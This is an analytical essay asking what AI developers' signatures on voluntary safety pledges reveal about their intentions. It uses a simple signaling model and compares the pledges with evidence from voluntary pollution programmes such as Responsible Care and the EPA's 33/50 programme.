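Some of these promises are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. xAI (2025) states in the 30 December 2025 version of its framework that it complies with the law. The Future of Life Institute found that several companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, while weakening their pledges to pause. The law may encourage both trends, because it penalises companies for breaking their published rules but not for removing strict rules before they become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues add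 that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

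## What can a decision to sign reveal about a company?

A signature on a voluntary pledge shows at most that the company expected to benefit overall from signing. How much the pledge would burden the company depends on whether it meant to keep its promise, which outsiders cannot see. If nobody punishes a breach, a company that does not intend to comply has as good a reason to sign as one that does. Research on older voluntary programmes also supports caution. When American chemical companies set up a programme to improve their environmental record, dirtier firms were more likely to belong to it, and members did not cut pollution faster than other firms.

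### A pledge with and without a penalty

Suppose a place on a government's list is worth 5 units to each of two invented companies, Alder and Birch, because it brings publicity, customers and access to officials. Alder already has a safety team, so keeping the promises would cost it only 1 more unit. Birch would have to build a team and delay its products, which would cost it 10 units.

If there is no penalty for a breach, both companies sign. Birch does nothing further and keeps the full gain of 5. Alder may do the promised work for other reasons, but the pledge gives it no incentive to, because complying would reduce its gain from 5 to 4.

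Now suppose the expected penalty for breaking the promise is 8. Alder signs, complies and gains 4. Birch would lose 5 if it signed and complied, and 3 if it signed and broke its promise, so it doesn't sign. The table also includes a smaller penalty for comparison.

| Expected penalty for a breach | Alder's best choice | Birch's best choice | What an outsider learns from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
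| 0 | Sign, with no reason to comply | Sign and do nothing (gains 5) | Nothing |
| 3 | Sign and comply (gains 4) | Sign and break the promise (gains 2) | Nothing |
| 8 | Sign and comply (gains 4) | Stay off the list | Which company can comply cheaply |

A penalty of 3 gives Alder a reason to keep its promise, but Birch still signs. The list distinguishes the two companies only when the penalty exceeds the benefit of being listed, which is 5 here. Suppose a more prestigious summit raised that benefit to 12. With a penalty of 8, Birch would sign, break its promise and still gain 4. The publicity that attracts companies to a pledge can therefore make their signatures less informative.

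The expected penalty for breaking a pledge is the chance that someone discovers the breach, multiplied by the loss that follows. A 10% chance of losing 80 gives an expected penalty of 8. If outsiders discover only one breach in 50, the loss would have to be 400 to give the same expected penalty. The Seoul commitments carry no fine, so any loss would have to come from the reactions of critics, customers, investors or staff. The expected penalty is likely to be smallest for promises that outsiders can hardly check, such as protecting model weights.

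A signature also reflects only what the company expected when it signed. Alder might sign when compliance costs 1, and find two years later that its best model is close to a danger threshold, a rival is about to overtake it, and keeping its promise to stop would cost 10. It would then have the same reason as Birch to break or rewrite the promise. The companies that have weakened their pledges to pause may have been sincere when they made them.

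### Spence's account of signals

The example follows reasoning that economists first developed for hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can observe applicants' education but not their productivity. He concluded that education can distinguish applicants only if the more productive ones can get it with less expense or effort.

In his numerical example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. A unit of education, counting effort as well as money, costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker a half. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got 1.5 units would end up with 0.5, so he does better without education and earns 1. A more productive worker who gets 1.5 units ends up with 1.25, so she does better with it. Employers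 then find that educated workers are more productive, so they keep paying them more.

Signing a pledge does not meet Spence's condition, because signing takes Birch no more effort than it takes Alder. Their costs differ only if they comply. A penalty for breaches links signing to that difference, because a company that signs must then comply or be penalized. Without a penalty, a signature doesn't help distinguish Birch from Alder.

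Spence also showed that a signal can persist even when it carries no information. Suppose the two kinds of worker are equally common, and employers pay 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Both kinds study, because both end up with more than 1 after subtracting the cost of education. Employers get workers worth 1.5 on average, as they expected, so they have no reason to drop the requirement. The same could happen with safety pledges. Once most well-known developers have signed, staying off the list looks bad, so the others sign too, whatever they intend to do.

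AI companies' signatures are more credible than the signals of Spence's job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Google and OpenAI make promises year after year to the same governments and journalists, so a company that breaks one pledge might find that nobody believes the next. This penalty seems mild so far. Mistral missed the February 2025 deadline for the safety framework it had promised in Seoul but was still able to sign the EU Code that summer.

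### Different motives, the same signature

Even if outsiders knew that a company gained from signing, they would not know how. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016), a working paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists motives that researchers have proposed for cutting pollution voluntarily. Companies may want to lower their costs, attract environmentally minded customers and investors, influence or delay regulation, or cover up conduct that has drawn criticism. AI companies may have similar motives, and some may also have felt pressure from the government hosting the pledge. Any of these reasons would lead a company to sign, so outsiders need other evidence to tell which ones applied.

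| Why the company signed | What else outsiders would expect to see |
|---|---|
| It already did what the pledge required | The practice began before the signature and did not speed up afterwards |
| It wanted to forestall a law | Signatures cluster around bills and hearings, and effort fades when the threat passes |
| The host government wanted it to | Companies from the host country sign more readily than similar companies elsewhere |
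| It wanted publicity or customers | It advertises the signature, does the visible work and neglects the rest |
| It meant to change | Its conduct changes more than that of similar companies that did not sign |

These clues are often ambiguous too. Anthropic published its safety framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments cannot have caused it, but they might have made the framework harder to abandon. Nvidia signed the White House commitments on the day its chief scientist testified to senators, but the White House chose the date. Naver and Samsung signed in their home capital, while two other South Korean companies at the summit did not sign. The White House signers gave much less public evidence of protecting model weights than of describing their products. This could mean they signed for publicity, but companies also have good reason to keep security measures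 secret.

Vague wording makes signatures even harder to interpret. If a loose promise lets Birch comply for 2 instead of 10, Birch will sign even when the penalty for a breach is 8, because token compliance leaves it with a gain of 3. Stronger enforcement would not help, since Birch has not broken its promise. Wang and colleagues warn that a company can appear to take significant action by making a public commitment while changing nothing. They recommend public reports, which would help show whether signers made changes they would not have made anyway.

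### Responsible Care and the dirtier firms

Comparing signers with other companies does not show whether signing changed their behaviour, because signers may have differed from the others before they signed. Researchers call this a selection effect. One way to deal with it is to compare how much each group changed instead of where each group ended up. Suppose a programme's members cut their pollution from 100 to 70 while similar non-members cut theirs from 100 to 80. The programme can account for at most 10 of the 30 points, and for none of them if its members were already improving that much faster before they joined.

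Pollution is a good subject for this method because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to a public inventory since 1987. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the inventory to study Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. The industry's reputation had suffered after events such as the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

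Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no specific pollution targets. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

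The study covered about 1,500 firms and 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level predicted by its size and type of production. Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected, were large, operated in dirtier parts of the industry or had names or brands that business students recognised. These firms had the most to gain from a better collective reputation, and the dirtier ones could also use membership as cover. Economists call it adverse selection when dirtier firms join for this reason. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this problem alongside moral hazard, where members join and then shirk, and free riding, where companies benefit from efforts they do not contribute to.

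Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that membership did harm but more confident that it had not helped. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a company could truthfully have advertised both its membership and a large improvement even if the two were unrelated.

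There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately than other firms, and so looked dirtier at the start. The trade association also required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, so many firms probably took part to keep their membership, which is a less deliberate choice than signing a pledge on its own merits. Still, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study, reached a similar conclusion about the programme's effect. It followed 2,735 factories from 1988 to 2001, corrected for selection, and found that members' factories did not reduce their pollution intensity relative to equivalent factories elsewhere.

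American nuclear power companies did better with a similar arrangement, according to research that King and Lenox cite. Their industry institute inspected plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A penalty like that would keep Birch off the list. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

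### The dispute over 33/50

The EPA's 33/50 programme resembled the AI pledges more closely, because a government invited individual companies to join. From 1991, the EPA asked them to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals to half their 1988 level by 1995. Companies could refuse or drop out without penalty. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning it would not scrutinise companies more for declining or treat them more leniently for joining.

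The EPA kept a record of the companies it invited, which is missing for the AI pledges. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, report that the agency wrote first to the 600 companies with the highest releases, then to 5,000 more in the summer of 1991 and another 2,500 over the next three years. About 1,300 joined, so roughly five in six of the invited companies did not.

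The 33/50 programme met its goal a year early, but some of the reduction would have happened anyway. Bi and Khanna (*Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, conference draft, 2008) note that an international treaty was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. Releases of those two fell by 86%, compared with 40% for the others. The 1988 baseline also let companies take credit for cuts they had made before the programme existed.

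Studies disagree about how much the programme reduced toxic releases. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and found, after correcting for selection, that participation reduced releases by a statistically significant amount between 1991 and 1993. Participation also lowered the companies' current return on investment, which suggests that they spent real money, but it raised their expected long-run profits. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at 19 groups of industries over a longer period and attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme.

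The 2011 study was designed to remove the effect of publicity. The EPA recognised a company as a participant even if only one of its factories took part, so a factory earned no extra recognition by making its own commitment. Among 2,034 factories owned by 197 participating companies, those that had made commitments did no better than those that had not. This is good evidence that the factory commitments achieved little by themselves. It does not rule out an effect on whole companies, because every factory in the comparison belonged to a company that had signed.

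Bi and Khanna included factories whose owners had stayed out of the programme, and found that participating factories cut releases at an annual rate 35% higher than others. Their later journal article, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), also found faster cuts by participants, but the effect was weaker when it classified whole companies, rather than individual factories, as participants. Based on these studies, 33/50 probably changed the conduct of some participants, but its headline reduction greatly overstated its effect. A company's participation was a poor guide to whether the programme had changed its conduct.

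### Early joiners, late joiners and companies that refused

In Bi and Khanna's draft, factories that joined the EPA's 33/50 program in its first year cut pollution the most, and later joiners did not cut significantly more than non-participants. Late joiners may have wanted to benefit from a reputation that others had earned. But the EPA had invited the biggest polluters first, and they had the most to cut, so early and late joiners differed in more than when they joined.

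Griffiths and colleagues cite research showing that companies that joined Waste Wise, another EPA programme, later or because it was free were also less likely to submit the annual reports it requested. In AI, two of the four late signers of the Seoul commitments had published no full safety framework by December 2025, compared with six of the first 16. This fits the same pattern, but the difference would have reversed if one more late signer had published.

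Results varied across other programmes. According to the research that Griffiths and colleagues review, members of Climate Wise improved only for a year or two, while members of the Strategic Goals Program did no better than others at first but did better later. Companies in the Department of Energy's Climate Challenge did not improve more than non-participants and may have done worse. Participants in the department's voluntary greenhouse gas registry increased their emissions while non-participants reduced theirs.

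Griffiths and colleagues studied a state programme in which the effect of being invited could be separated from the effect of joining. In September 2007 Ohio invited 100 of its largest polluters to join its Tox-Minus Initiative and gave them a month to reply. Forty-four joined, along with nine uninvited factories. As in the Seoul commitments, participants set their own targets. All 53 reported on their progress in the first year, but only 42 did so in the next.

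The researchers matched participants with similar non-participants and compared emissions before and after the programme began. Invited factories significantly cut air pollution whether or not they joined, though participants made larger cuts in emissions that the Clean Air Act already regulated. One explanation is that factories took the invitation as a sign that officials were watching them, and that this mattered more than their reply. If so, a company that refuses a pledge may still improve its conduct, and anyone judging it by the refusal alone would miss the improvement.

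### Why AI is harder to judge

Researchers could evaluate these programmes because factories had to report their emissions whether or not they had joined. AI developers have mostly chosen what to publish about safety. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and only on what those companies disclosed, so their study cannot show whether signers improved more than non-signers. King and Lenox warned that a study like their own would be almost impossible in many industries.

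The sample is also too small. Bi and Khanna had data on more than 12,000 factories, while the White House, Seoul and Forum lists together contain 26 companies, and only a few leading developers are on none of them. With so few companies, one unusual case, such as Inflection losing most of its staff to Microsoft, can change an average considerably.

The promises also differ. A chemical company that promised to cut emissions could estimate the expense in advance, but a Seoul signer promised to give up a future model if it proved too dangerous, without knowing what that model would be worth. Everyday pollution also leaves a record every year, while the Seoul thresholds concern disasters that may never happen. King and Lenox noted that chemical accidents were too rare to reveal much about how well a firm managed its risks. Similarly, a year without an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that a signer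 kept its promise.

The older results are therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect AI pledges have had. They do show that pledges can attract companies with worse records, and that an industry can improve quickly while its pledge contributes little.

### Stronger evidence than a name on a list

Signing a pledge is strong evidence that a company intends to keep its promises only if sincere companies are much more likely to sign than others. Suppose that half of the companies a government invites are sincere, and that 95% of the sincere companies and 80% of the others sign. A signature then raises the chance that a company is sincere from 50% to only 54%, while a refusal lowers it to 20%. When almost every company signs, a refusal reveals more than a signature, provided that outsiders know the company was invited.

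The following kinds of evidence run from the weakest to the strongest.

1. A bare signature or absence is the weakest, because insincere companies can sign and absent ones may never have been asked.
2. A refusal of a documented invitation shows that the company expected signing to cost more than it was worth. Meta's rejection of the EU Code is the best example from the period. But the cost it had in mind may have been legal risk and not safety work, and the Ohio factories show that a company can refuse and still improve.
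3. A partial signature reveals which promises a company objects to. A general wish for publicity or pressure from officials cannot explain why xAI accepted the EU Code's safety chapter and left out the other two. It may still have chosen that chapter because it already did most of what the chapter required.
4. A costly change after signing is stronger if no law required it and similar companies that had not signed did not make it. Nvidia's publication of a safety framework after it joined the Seoul list was a change, but a fairly cheap one. Withholding a profitable model because it had crossed a published threshold would count for much more, especially if a rival that had not signed released a similar model.
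5. Internal records could show what the company expected before it signed, such as an estimate of what compliance would cost, advice from its lawyers or a budget for new tests. Minutes of later release decisions could show whether anyone consulted the pledge. This is the only evidence on the list that bears directly on motive, and outsiders rarely see it unless a court case, an official investigation or a leak brings it out. Even then, executives who expect others to read their emails may have chosen their words accordingly.
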